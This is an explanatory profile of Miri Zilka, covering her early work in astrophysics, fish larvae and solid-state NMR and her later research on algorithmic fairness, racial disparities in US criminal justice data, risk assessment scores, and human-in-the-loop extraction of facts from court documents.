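# Miri Zilka: education, career and research in responsible machine learning

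## Who is Miri Zilka, and what did she work on before Cambridge?

Miri Zilka has been Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge since February 2026. She studies how public bodies use algorithms in criminal justice and social care. She trained as a physicist, and her earlier papers are about stars at the centre of the Milky Way, how fish larvae feed and how molecules pack in crystals.

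### Fairness in machine learning

Machine learning programs find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. A program trained on thousands of old loan records, for instance, can estimate whether a new borrower will repay. Responsible machine learning is research on building and using such systems so that they are fair, transparent and accountable to the people they affect. It includes algorithmic fairness, the study of whether algorithms treat groups of people justly and how to measure and correct unjust treatment.

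Researchers disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. Some say it should make similar decisions about similar individuals. Others want it to make favourable decisions about men and women at roughly the same rate. Often no algorithm can do both. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores above 70 in an entrance test, and 40% of the men who apply do so but only 20% of the women. This rule treats applicants with the same score alike, but it admits men at twice the rate of women. If the college lowers the mark for women until the rates match, a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions. Better software does not remove this conflict, and the law limits how an organisation may resolve it.

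A bad shoe recommendation from an online shop does little harm, but if a court relies on a mistaken estimate that a defendant will reoffend, the defendant may wait for trial in jail. On her University of Cambridge staff profile (*Miri Zilka*), Zilka gives four reasons for singling out areas such as criminal justice and social care: decisions there can change a life, the people concerned cannot opt out, protective laws such as the GDPR (the EU's general data protection regulation) do not apply, and wrong predictions can do significant harm. The legal point holds better for policing than for social care. Police forces follow separate data protection rules when they process data to fight crime, but the GDPR does cover a council's social services department.

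### Stars and fish larvae

Zilka has a dual BSc in physics and biology and an MSc in physics from Tel Aviv University, and a PhD in Analytical Science (Physics) from the University of Warwick. Her University of Cambridge biography, *Dr Miri Zilka*, dates the doctorate to 2018. The dates of the Tel Aviv degrees are not on record.

Her first two papers came from a collaboration between Tel Aviv and the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics in Germany. Both concern the region within a few light years of Sagittarius A*, the black hole of about four million solar masses at the centre of the galaxy. Its gravity should pull gas clouds apart before they collapse into stars, but more than a hundred massive young stars are close to it.

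In *An Extremely Top-Heavy IMF in the Galactic Center Stellar Disks*, Bartko, Martins and colleagues (2009) surveyed the center of the galaxy with a spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope in Chile and identified 177 young stars. Most lie in two warped disks or in a tight clump around the black hole. Heavy stars are unusually common in the disks, where stars ten times as massive are only about three times rarer. Among the young stars farther out, they are roughly 140 times rarer, which is close to normal for the galaxy.

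One possible explanation was that the stars had formed elsewhere as a cluster, which then drifted inwards and lost its lighter members on the way. If so, the missing light stars should lie just outside the disks. Bartko and his co-authors calculated that about 49 stars of the right brightness should be there, but observed 13. They concluded that the disk stars formed where they are now, about six million years ago. Zilka was 21st of the 22 authors.

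She was third of ten authors on the next paper, which dealt with the region's older stars. In *The star formation history of the Milky Way's Nuclear Star Cluster*, Pfuhl, Fritz and colleagues (2011) narrowed a list of some 6,000 stars to 450 cool giants with good spectra. They determined each giant's temperature from how strongly carbon monoxide in its atmosphere absorbed infrared light. They then plotted temperature against brightness and looked for the mixture of ages that best reproduced the plot. In the best fit, star formation peaked about ten billion years ago, fell to a deep minimum one to two billion years ago and rose again in the last few hundred million years. Roughly 80% of the stellar mass was more than five billion years old.

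Later work has mostly supported that outline. Rainer Schödel and colleagues, in *The Milky Way's nuclear star cluster* (2020), confirmed the minimum and found that most of the cluster formed earlier than previously thought, with about 80% of the original mass forming at least ten billion years ago. The later part of the history is less certain. A star rich in heavy elements is cooler than a star of the same age with fewer of them, so a fit that gets the composition wrong can also get the age wrong. Chen, Do and colleagues, in *The Star Formation History of the Milky Way's Nuclear Star Cluster* (2022), added composition measurements for 770 stars. Their best fit has two components, and the smaller one could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 billion years old.

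Zilka's biology papers, written with the marine biologist Roi Holzman, are about fish larvae. Fish catch prey by sucking in water, but this works badly for an animal a few millimetres long because water is so viscous at that scale. Holzman, Zilka and two co-authors wrote about this constraint in *Integrative and Comparative Biology* in 2015. Larvae also strike at prey rarely and very fast, so finding the strikes in hours of high-speed video is slow work. For a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, on which Zilka was second author, the team trained software to detect the strikes. This paper is her earliest to use machine learning.

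### How molecules pack in a crystal

At Warwick, Zilka moved to solid-state nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), working with the physicist Steven Brown and Jonathan Yates, who develops methods for calculating NMR spectra. Solid-state NMR reveals what surrounds each atom in a solid. Drug companies care about this because the same molecule can often crystallise in several ways, and how the molecules pack together affects properties such as how readily a tablet dissolves.

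Some atomic nuclei, including those of hydrogen and carbon-13, behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field they absorb radio waves at a frequency set by the exact field at the nucleus. The surrounding electrons circulate in response to the outside field and usually weaken it a little, an effect called shielding. Chemists express the result as a chemical shift, δ, in parts per million. It is approximately the shielding σ in a reference compound minus the shielding at the nucleus of interest:

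δ ≈ σ(reference) − σ(nucleus)

In a crystal, neighbouring molecules also change the shielding. A hydrogen bond draws electrons away from a hydrogen atom and raises its shift, while a flat carbon ring lying over the atom can lower it. The spectrum therefore depends on how the molecules are packed, but nobody can read the packing directly from it because different arrangements can produce similar peaks.

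So researchers work from the other end:

1. They take a candidate structure, often from X-ray diffraction, and calculate the shielding at every nucleus in it with density functional theory, a standard way of approximating the quantum mechanics of electrons.
2. They compare the calculated shifts with the measured ones. A good match supports the structure, and a poor one sends them back to refine or replace it.
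3. They lift one molecule out of the computed crystal, hold its atoms in place and calculate its shifts again in isolation. The change from isolated molecule to crystal is the effect of packing.

This yields one number per atom, which combines the effects of all its neighbours. In 2017 Zilka, Simone Sturniolo, Brown and Yates published a way to break that number down by where in the crystal each contribution comes from. The magnetic field sets up currents in the electrons throughout the crystal, and the current at each point adds to or subtracts from the shielding at a chosen nucleus. The researchers mapped these contributions and called the map a magnetic shielding contribution field. A chemist can use it to trace part of an atom's shift to one interaction, such as that with a ring in a neighbouring molecule. The researchers applied the method to 71 molecular crystals, and then to three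 more detailed examples from pharmaceuticals and supramolecular chemistry, the study of assemblies of molecules.

They also worked out how the map relates to an older quantity, the nucleus-independent chemical shift. This is the shielding that the neighbours' currents produce at a given position, whether or not a nucleus is there. *How to perform Nucleus Independent Chemical Shift Calculations using CASTEP and Pynics*, a guide from the CCP-NC, a British group that supports NMR computing, shows the calculation for furosemide, a diuretic that Zilka, Brown and Yates also studied in a 2019 paper. The user runs the calculation for the full crystal, for a single molecule, and for the crystal with that molecule removed. The last run gives the neighbours' direct magnetic effect. The rest of the packing shift comes from changes in the molecule's own electrons, for example where a hydrogen bond has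 displaced them.

All this requires a candidate structure, which X-ray diffraction does not always provide. In *Ab initio random structure searching of organic molecular solids*, Zilka, Dudenko and colleagues (2017) tested a way of generating candidates by computer alone. The program places molecules at random in a small repeating cell, adjusts each arrangement until it reaches a low-energy point and keeps the best. They used *m*-aminobenzoic acid, which has several known crystal forms, and compared the 11 structures of lowest energy with two of those forms, using X-ray data taken at low temperature. They also showed that comparing computed and measured NMR values could distinguish different patterns of hydrogen bonding. This independent check is useful because energy alone is a weak guide when several candidates have similar energies.

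### Sussex and positive action

Zilka's next known post was as Research Fellow in Machine Learning at the University of Sussex, where she worked on fairness, equality and access. Novi Quadrianto, a professor of machine learning there, lists her among his former postdocs on the university's *Prof Novi Quadrianto* page, dated only 2021. King's College, Cambridge appointed her a research associate the same year, according to its *Miri Zilka* page, so she probably left Sussex in 2021. There is no record of when she arrived at Sussex or why she left physics. Her last NMR papers came out in 2019 and her first on fairness in 2021.

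Zilka's first fairness paper was *An algorithmic framework for positive action* (2021). She wrote it with Oliver Thomas, the first author and then a doctoral student of Quadrianto's, as well as Quadrianto and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. BayesianGDPR, a European project, funded the work. According to BCAM's *Bayesian Models and Algorithms for Fairness and Transparency*, the project aims to build the GDPR's non-discrimination principles into machine learning systems.

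Positive action is a legal term, which Thomas and colleagues define as voluntary, lawful action to address an imbalance of opportunity affecting people from under-represented groups. Loughborough University's *Positive Action Guidance* gives mentoring, bursaries, reserved places on some training courses, and targets (but not quotas) for participation as examples. By contrast, the University of Dundee's *Positive action or positive discrimination* factsheet classes positive discrimination as a form of discrimination, in which an organisation favours someone by treating them differently. British law generally forbids positive discrimination, but lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group when two candidates are equally well qualified.

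This is a problem for the usual technical remedies. A programmer who wants equal acceptance rates can set a different pass mark for each group, as in the college example, but the system then treats individuals differently because of their sex or race. Thomas, Zilka and their co-authors wanted to advance equal representation without giving up the right to equal treatment.

They built on an idea that Matt Kusner and colleagues had put forward in 2017 in *Counterfactual fairness*. A prediction about a person is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from membership changed too. In symbols, for a person with features x in group a, and for any other group a′:

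P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the model would have made if the person had been in group a′, and y is any possible outcome. Changing "female" to "male" on an application form is not enough to test this, because sex may also have affected the rest of the application. Suppose a school steered girls away from advanced mathematics, and an engineering department now scores applicants partly on the mathematics they have taken. The analyst needs a causal model in which sex influences course choice and courses influence the score. The analyst uses a woman's record to estimate what does not depend on her sex, such as her ability, then switches the sex in the model, works out which courses she would have taken, and scores her again.

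The framework of Thomas and colleagues uses this kind of comparison to accept each candidate, reject them, or flag them for possible positive action. Presumably, clear cases get the same result in both versions of the person, and the flag marks people whose group changed the result. The organisation can then consider lawful positive action for those people without changing the pass mark for everyone in the group. The work was a first attempt to bring positive action into machine learning, and it produced a procedure rather than a finding about any real employer or university.

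The procedure depends heavily on the causal model. Nobody can observe what would have happened to an applicant had she grown up as a boy, and two models that fit the same records equally well can predict different outcomes. Whether some people are flagged would then depend on an assumption the analyst made.

In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) also raise a legal objection to a whole class of fairness methods. They argue that these interventions often should not count as positive action, because that label assumes the uncorrected system was neutral, and often it was not. If the engineering department's model underrates women because its training data were skewed, correcting the score only stops the department from discriminating, which it already has a duty not to do. The label matters in practice because positive action is optional and courts enforce its limits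 strictly. Some of the people flagged under the 2021 scheme might have a claim to be accepted outright.

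## What has she done at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute?

Zilka joined the Machine Learning Group in Cambridge's Department of Engineering as a Research Associate, probably in 2021. Adrian Weller, a co-author of the positive action paper, already worked at Cambridge and became her most frequent collaborator. Zilka has been at Cambridge ever since, often in several posts at once. For a time she also worked part-time at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

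| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Research Associate, Machine Learning Group | from about 2021 |
| College Research Associate, King's College | from 2021, over by mid-2026 |
| Part-time secondment, Alan Turing Institute | early 2022, exact dates unknown |
| Leverhulme Early Career Fellow | award in 2021, planned start in May 2022, over by mid-2026 |
| Associate Fellow, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | by 2024, over by mid-2026 |
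| Senior Research Associate, Machine Learning Group | by 2024 |
| Assistant Research Professor | by late 2025 |
| Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning | since February 2026 |

The end dates come from her University of Cambridge policy profile, where by mid-2026 the King's, Leverhulme and associate posts were in the past.

### The Turing secondment

Readers can easily mistake her Turing secondment for a current post, because an outdated biography that is still online describes it as one. The biography is from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies the effects of AI, and dates from before May 2022.

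Her papers are a better guide. In March 2022, *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), which compared police records with drug surveys, listed her affiliations as Cambridge and the Turing. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022), a survey of the software that British police, courts and prisons use, listed the same two in May. By September she gave only Cambridge, although Weller still gave both. The secondment probably ended around the middle of 2022, but this is weak evidence, since authors sometimes list where they did the work rather than where they are now.

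What she did there is also uncertain. The Turing helped fund her part in the marijuana study. It also issued a report on police attitudes to transparency, *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (Oswald, Chambers and colleagues, 2022), with Zilka as fifth author. But Northumbria University listed the Turing as an affiliation for Marion Oswald and only Cambridge for Zilka when it announced the report in *Research on a new government standard to increase transparency*. The report may therefore have been unrelated to the secondment.

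### A fellowship on causal models

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded Zilka an Early Career Fellowship in 2021 (grant ECF-2021-429). Her stated aim was to develop a human-centric framework for evaluating and mitigating risk in causal models.

A causal model shows what influences what, usually as a diagram of arrows with a probability or equation for each effect. An analyst can use it to work out what an intervention would do. An ordinary predictive model only captures what tends to occur together, which can mislead.

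In a hypothetical prison, half the prisoners are keen to change their lives, and 80% of them take a training course, compared with 20% of the rest. The course has no effect, so 20% of the keen prisoners and 60% of the others reoffend whether or not they take it. But only 28% of those who take the course reoffend, compared with 52% of those who don't, because most of those who take it were already keen to change. A program that looks only for patterns would rate the course as very effective.

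With a causal model, the analyst can ask what would happen if every prisoner took the course. If T is taking the course, Y is reoffending and m is whether a prisoner is keen, then:

P(Y | do(T)) = Σₘ P(Y | T, m) × P(m)

Here, do(T) means putting everyone on the course. The formula weights each group by its share of all prisoners, not by its share of the people who chose the course. That gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, the same rate as if nobody took the course.

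This works only if the analyst has thought of keenness and can measure it. If not, the model can give a confident wrong answer, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. Zilka presumably had risks like this in mind, though it is unclear how far the framework got. She credited the grant in the marijuana study and in *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with people in policing. Neither paper is about causal models.

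The fellowship's dates are uncertain too. Leverhulme fellowships of this kind normally last three years, so one that began in May 2022 would have ended in spring 2025. But Zilka still called herself a Leverhulme fellow on her Cambridge engineering profile when she announced the February 2026 post. She may have started late, or the Trust may have extended the fellowship.

### Collaborators

Weller co-authored most of her papers from 2021 to 2023, and the grant that funded his AI fellowship also helped to support her. Her other collaborators came from several fields. The subject needs that range because a machine learning researcher can measure a disparity in arrests without knowing what the law requires or how an officer decides whom to stop.

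Bradley Butcher was at Sussex, so Zilka may know him from her time there. He, Chris Robinson and Riccardo Fogliato published the code and data for the marijuana study. Fogliato, then at Carnegie Mellon University, had already examined whether arrests are a fair stand-in for offences. Carolyn Ashurst of the Turing worked on the marijuana study and later on the police interviews.

Two of her collaborators are legal scholars. Holli Sargeant, at Cambridge, shared the lead on the survey of British tools, and Oswald, at Northumbria and the Turing, led the 2022 report on transparency. Jiri Hron, a machine learning researcher who went on to Google DeepMind, worked on the software and later on a study of Police Scotland. He helped build ELICIT, a program that finds relevant passages in long documents and suggests answers for a person to check, which Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023) presented in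 *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*.

Darren Cook of the University of Liverpool contributed expertise in psychology to his work with Zilka. They published a computational study of political interviews in 2021. *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could do labelling that had taken an expert more than 600 hours. The data came from 24 online chats between adults later convicted of grooming and decoys who posed as children. The expert, who had a background in forensic psychology, had marked each of the offenders' 6,772 messages for eleven behaviours, such as building rapport or testing boundaries.

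The results were mixed. The model's best F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it identifies, was 86%, for messages about communication and coordination. But 73% of messages belonged in that category, so a program that put every message there would have scored about 84%. The result for rapport building is more impressive, because only 15% of messages showed it. The score for that category rose from 61% to 81% when the model processed five messages at once instead of one, though it varied considerably between runs. The score for encouragement and challenges never exceeded 29%.

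The researchers also compared the model's labels with people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two sets of human labels agreed at 0.8, and the model agreed with them at 0.62 on average. Even that figure may overstate the model's agreement with people, because the second set came from a person who judged the model's answers rather than labelling the messages afresh.

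### How mathematicians used chatbots in 2023

Zilka was fifth of 14 authors on a larger project about how people use language models. Katherine Collins and Albert Jiang led the project, and Weller and Mateja Jamnik were the senior authors. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in June 2024.

Developers usually test a model by giving it a question and marking the answer. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a person can reply. They built a platform called CheckMate, where people from undergraduates to professors tried to prove university-level theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using. Participants rated every response from 0 to 6 for both correctness and helpfulness, and the team released 261 of these interactions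 as a dataset.

The two ratings had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. One participant found several critical errors in a GPT-4 answer but still called it somewhat useful, because it had the outline of a correct proof and named the right theorem. Other answers were entirely correct but too long-winded to help much.

The correlation probably overstates how closely helpfulness depends on real correctness, because the same person gave both scores. Some participants who doubted they could solve a problem themselves later rated a wrong proof as completely correct. Collins and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested having outsiders check the conversations.

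In more than 90% of opening messages, participants asked for a definition, asked a general question, requested a single step or pasted in the whole problem. Those with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem. Many participants later tried to correct the model, which would apologise and repeat the mistake, sometimes for several rounds, until the participants gave up.

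Three mathematicians examined GPT-4 more closely. William Hart asked it to prove that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + ⋯)))

and found that it treated the expression under every root as the same. Hints got it onto a sensible route, but it then made elementary mistakes in algebra. Timothy Gowers noticed that when he asked for an example with certain properties, it tended to produce one first and justify it afterwards, often badly. A mathematician would normally work out what the example must look like before writing one down.

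These observations about algebra are out of date, since current models are far better at mathematics. But it is still a problem when users cannot check an answer, because even a better model can be wrong, and its mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Policy work

Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy arranges meetings between academics and officials, whom it calls Policy Fellows. In *Case study 2024*, Zilka (2024) described the results of her meetings. One led to an invitation to present at 10 Downing Street the following week, though the date and subject of that talk are not on record. Another led to a collaboration with Jo Reilly, who leads work on criminal exploitation at the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence. They were looking at how to protect against organised crime's misuse of AI.

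She also held a fellowship from CAPE (Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement), a scheme that connects academics with public bodies. Through it she did policy research with Police Scotland and saw how different incentives put pressure on a force to innovate. This work may have led to the study in which she, Hron, Caitlin Kearney and Helen Kosc consulted 40 of the force's practitioners. Kosc, a doctoral student in sociology, talked with them in workshops, according to the University of Oxford's *Police Scotland practitioners advocate for systemic overhaul in data science integration*.

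Zilka wrote her account to encourage other academics to meet Policy Fellows. She did not claim that any of these contacts had changed a policy, but she wrote that they informed her choice of research by showing her the government's priorities.

### The present post and teaching

Since February 2026 Zilka has worked for both the Department of Engineering and the Leverhulme Centre, according to her University of Cambridge course profile. Her new title differs from the old one by a single word, but the jobs are different. An Assistant Research Professor holds a research post, while an Assistant Professor at Cambridge both teaches and does research, and is roughly what the university used to call a lecturer.

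Before she took up the post, she advertised for one or two PhD students to start in autumn 2026. The topics on her *prospective students* page include bias in life-changing decisions, cooperation between people and AI, and using causal inference to audit deployed systems. The last of these continues her interest in causal models from the fellowship. She also offered a joint place with Moritz Hardt through a programme that Cambridge runs with Tübingen in Germany. Hardt is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and one of the best-known researchers on algorithmic fairness. It is not known whether anyone took up these places. She also supervises master's projects in engineering and on the university's AI ethics courses.

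Zilka has also worked on short courses for professionals, sold through Cambridge Advance Online. The University of Cambridge names her as one of the convenors who helped shape a six-week course on responsible AI, with modules on risk, security, bias and justice. It also scheduled a four-week course on AI strategy for senior leaders for October 2026, priced at US$3,870. Zilka appears to lead this course, since the aims on her profile closely match the university's description of it. Participants start with a problem in their own organisation and work out whether AI is the right response.

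## What did she find about criminal justice data and racial disparities?

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Police know only about offences that people report or officers discover, so researchers and software developers usually treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes. In three studies from 2022 and 2023, Zilka and her co-authors examined how this distorts research and risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Officials use these instruments in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

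The main problem is differential enforcement, in which the same offence leads to arrest more often for some groups or places than for others. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 members and commit 500 offences a year. Police make an arrest for 10% of the offences in A and 30% of those in B, which gives 50 arrests in A and 150 in B. A score that reflects only past arrests will rate members of B as three times as risky on average, although the two groups offend at the same rate.

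Checking the score against later arrests does not expose the mistake. If enforcement stays the same, police will again make three times as many arrests in B, and the score will look accurate. Comparing people with identical arrest records does not help either. A has ten offences for every arrest and B has only about three, so someone from A with one arrest has probably committed more offences than someone from B with one arrest. Yet the tool looks fair if it gives them both the same score.

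### What the public data leave out

Much of the research on fair algorithms relies on about 10,000 records from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica, an American news organisation, released in 2016. The records include the scores that defendants had received from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. ProPublica's journalists concluded that COMPAS was racially biased, which other researchers disputed. The data then became a standard test for new fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, warned that such datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors, and that people often use them without considering how the justice system works.

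Zilka, Butcher and Weller (2022), in *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets*, searched a national archive for alternatives and added some datasets that were already popular. They kept only public US data in table form with records from after 2000. They found 30 datasets and wrote datasheets for 15. A datasheet is a structured description of how the data were collected and what they can and cannot support. The *Neulaw datasheet*, for example, which covers a large collection of court records, includes a warning that the defendants probably knew of the charges against them but are unlikely to have agreed to the use of their records in research.

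Only three of the datasets had direct information on offending, including offences unknown to the police:

- **The National Crime Victimization Survey**, in which interviewers ask about 240,000 people whether they have been victims of crime.
- **The National Survey on Drug Use and Health**, in which about 70,000 people answer questions about their own drug use and drink-driving.
- **Pathways to Desistance**, whose researchers interviewed 1,354 young offenders repeatedly over seven years and also obtained their arrest and court records.

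Pathways comes closest to the data needed to study this subject, because it records both offences and arrests for the same people. But all of its participants had been convicted of a serious offence, so they do not represent the general population.

Of the four datasets on charges and trials, only one had full criminal histories, and it covered 22,986 adults charged in Virginia in a single month. The police datasets had no identifier for individuals, so researchers could not use them to study reoffending. Nor could they link individuals across any of the datasets. The race data was also flawed, because some police agencies record Hispanic people as white.

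Zilka and colleagues did not claim to have found everything, and they left out other countries, where comparable data are often not public. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) have since narrowed one gap with *WCLD*, a dataset of 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin that includes information on prior records and reoffending. But these are still court records, so they do not cover offences that never reached a court.

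### Marijuana enforcement

With no dataset that covered both offending and arrests for the general population, the marijuana study combined two. Butcher and colleagues took incidents from the FBI's national reporting system for 2017 to 2019 and estimated offending from the drug survey. They kept only incidents in which someone had used, possessed or bought marijuana, with no other type of offence involved. For each county they then calculated:

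enforcement rate = recorded incidents ÷ estimated offences

enforcement ratio = rate for Black people ÷ rate for white people

A ratio of 2 means that an offence by a Black person is twice as likely to enter police records as one by a white person. The researchers estimated offences by using the survey to work out how often people of each race, sex, age group and poverty status used marijuana, then multiplying this by the number of such people in the county. They counted each day of use as one offence.

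The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 counties, about 70% of those with data, and above 5 in 734. Only 13 counties had a ratio below 0.5, the equivalent disparity in the other direction.

Differences in how people buy the drug explain part of this. Among male users aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, Black users bought marijuana on an average of 10 days a month and white users on 7. About 35% of the Black users reported buying in public, compared with 20% of the white users. When the researchers counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 574.

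The ratio therefore does not measure police prejudice. Some of the disparity may arise because Black users are more likely to buy or carry marijuana where officers can see them. But a risk score that counts arrests is still flawed, because arrests are a poor way to compare how much people of different races have offended, whether officers are prejudiced or just notice outdoor deals more easily.

The disparity persisted after legalisation. Recorded incidents fell in all six states that legalised marijuana during the 2010s and had enough data, but the enforcement ratio rose in four of them. One possible reason is that public use generally remained illegal. The pattern also appeared in enforcement of driving under the influence, where the ratio was above 2 in 73% of counties.

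All these estimates depend on self-reported drug use. There is evidence that both groups underreport their use and that Black respondents may do so more, which would make the ratio too high. Butcher and colleagues judged this difference too small to explain their results. Police records also count many Hispanic people as white, so if Hispanic people also face heavier enforcement, the white rate is too high and the ratio too low. The researchers also had to assume that people with similar characteristics use marijuana equally often in different counties.

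### From arrests to risk scores

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much these differences affect risk scores. They took a random sample of 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, and calculated four scores for each person. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, and estimate the risk of any new arrest and of a new arrest for violence. The others were VPRAI, Virginia's pretrial instrument, and OGRS3, a British tool that predicts reconviction. None of the four scores uses race. The researchers left out COMPAS because its formula is not public.

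They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age band with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The gaps in score were small. They then estimated the offences that had not led to arrest:

1. They estimated arrest rates by race, sex and age. For drugs and drink-driving, they took the people who admitted an offence in the drug survey and calculated the share who had also been in police custody for it. For violence, sexual offences and property crime, they used victims' descriptions of the offender and reports of whether an arrest followed.
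2. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate. If a group had 60 arrests for an offence and an arrest rate of 2%, for instance, it would have committed about 3,000 such offences.
3. They chose a share of these offences, λ, to assign to people with an arrest record, since the Texas data contained nobody else. They then subtracted the known arrests: unrecorded offences = λ × (arrests ÷ arrest rate) − arrests. In the main results λ is 1, so the group in the example would have 2,940 unrecorded offences.
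4. They distributed these offences at random within the group, giving a higher chance to people with previous arrests for the same crime. Only arrests from a ten-year window counted, so that one arrest at 18 did not affect someone at 40.
5. They matched Black and white people again, this time on arrests and estimated offences together.

The resulting records are part real and part synthetic. They are meant to give each group a plausible amount of crime, not to be accurate for any individual. The gaps below are percentages of each score's range.

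| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| OGRS3 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| VPRAI | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The two comparisons used the same scores but different criteria for who counted as similar. On these estimates, a white person with two arrests had often committed more offences than a Black person with two arrests, so matching on arrests hid most of the gap.

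These percentages are differences in scores, not in the probability of reoffending. The first score runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point. This average gap is modest, but it could matter to people near a cut-off. The gap is probably smaller for violent arrests because the general score includes drug and drink-driving offences, for which arrest rates differ widely by race.

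The researchers found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but they considered that result unreliable. The victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders to give separate arrest rates, so the researchers used the white rates for those crimes. The creators of the Texas database had also used surnames to guess who was Hispanic.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The direction of the Black–white result is better supported than its size. Zilka and colleagues varied λ from 0.3 to 1, estimated it from data, changed how strongly earlier arrests affected the distribution of unrecorded offences, and tried different time windows. The gap persisted throughout, although it was usually a little smaller with the estimated λ. But there are no public data on how unrecorded offences are spread among people with different arrest histories, and the researchers assumed the same rule held for every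 group and crime.

They also applied national arrest rates to one Texas county. The surveys miss some relevant people, including prisoners, and victims may misjudge an offender's race. Drug use is also self-reported, so if Black respondents conceal it more often than white respondents do, the survey overstates their arrest rate, and the estimated gap in risk scores will probably be too large.

To test how sensitive the result is to arrest rates, the researchers multiplied the rates for Black people by five, and the gap for the general Public Safety Assessment score doubled to 14.2%. They tested only larger disparities, so it is unclear how quickly the gap would shrink if the surveys exaggerate the difference.

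Defenders of risk assessment instruments can point out that human judgment, the alternative, has its own biases. Zilka and colleagues accept that statistical predictions beat experts with the same information in some studies. But better predictions do not necessarily change decisions. They also cite a study of Virginia in which judges' adoption of a risk assessment tool changed neither incarceration rates nor racial disparities in sentencing.

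Another defence concerns base rates, meaning how common reoffending is in each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe this argument before rejecting it. In their account, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute Black defendants' higher COMPAS scores partly to their longer arrest records, which help predict reoffending. If so, adjusting the scores to equalise error rates could mean releasing more people who go on to commit crimes. But researchers usually measure reoffending by rearrest, so a tool can predict rearrest equally well for both groups and still overstate how much one of them offends.

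Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. They also say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, but without such data it is also impossible to show that the groups offend equally. The method in the 2023 study avoids this difficulty by estimating each group's offending separately, without assuming that the totals are the same.

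In their own analysis of the ProPublica data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that Black defendants' risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They argue that making a tool fairer need not make it worse at predicting crime, because the usual estimates of lost accuracy treat arrests as an accurate measure of crime. This is a good reason to distrust those estimates, but without a record of actual offending, nobody can check whether the fairer scores predict crime better.

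Other recent evidence seems more favourable to the tools. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examines how soon people in the COMPAS data reoffended, and detects no racial disparity within each risk group over short follow-up periods. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, including Zilka, report that the developers of British tools also leave out race and check their predictions for different ethnic groups. Checks like these can show whether a score predicts official records equally well for each group, but they cannot detect a bias that affects both the score and the records.

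Zilka and colleagues recommended that developers of risk assessment tools give less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest varies widely between groups, and test each tool against local enforcement patterns. They did not call for a ban on risk assessment. In the long term, they wanted studies that follow the same people's offending and arrests over time.

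### Extracting facts from court documents

Official datasets also tend to omit details about the victim and the circumstances that made an offence more or less serious. A judge's sentencing remarks often include these details, but reading thousands of pages takes too long. Zilka and Butcher's program ELICIT speeds up the reading but keeps a person in charge of the answers, a design known as human-in-the-loop.

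A user of ELICIT first chooses the questions, such as whether the victim was vulnerable. Several automatic methods, from keyword searches to language models, then look for relevant passages and suggest answers. The program merges overlapping suggestions and ranks the rest. The user reads each passage, opens more of the document if necessary, and selects the answer, whereas similar systems often choose the final answer by a weighted vote of the methods' suggestions.

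Butcher and colleagues tested it on British murder cases and on the grooming chats from Zilka's earlier work with Cook. For the murder cases, they compared its results with facts they had extracted by hand from 20 sets of sentencing remarks, each 500 to 14,000 words long. With one suggestion from each method, a document took 102 seconds on average, whatever its length. This was about ten times faster than manual reading for documents of 4,000 words or more. For the chats, it was about twenty times faster.

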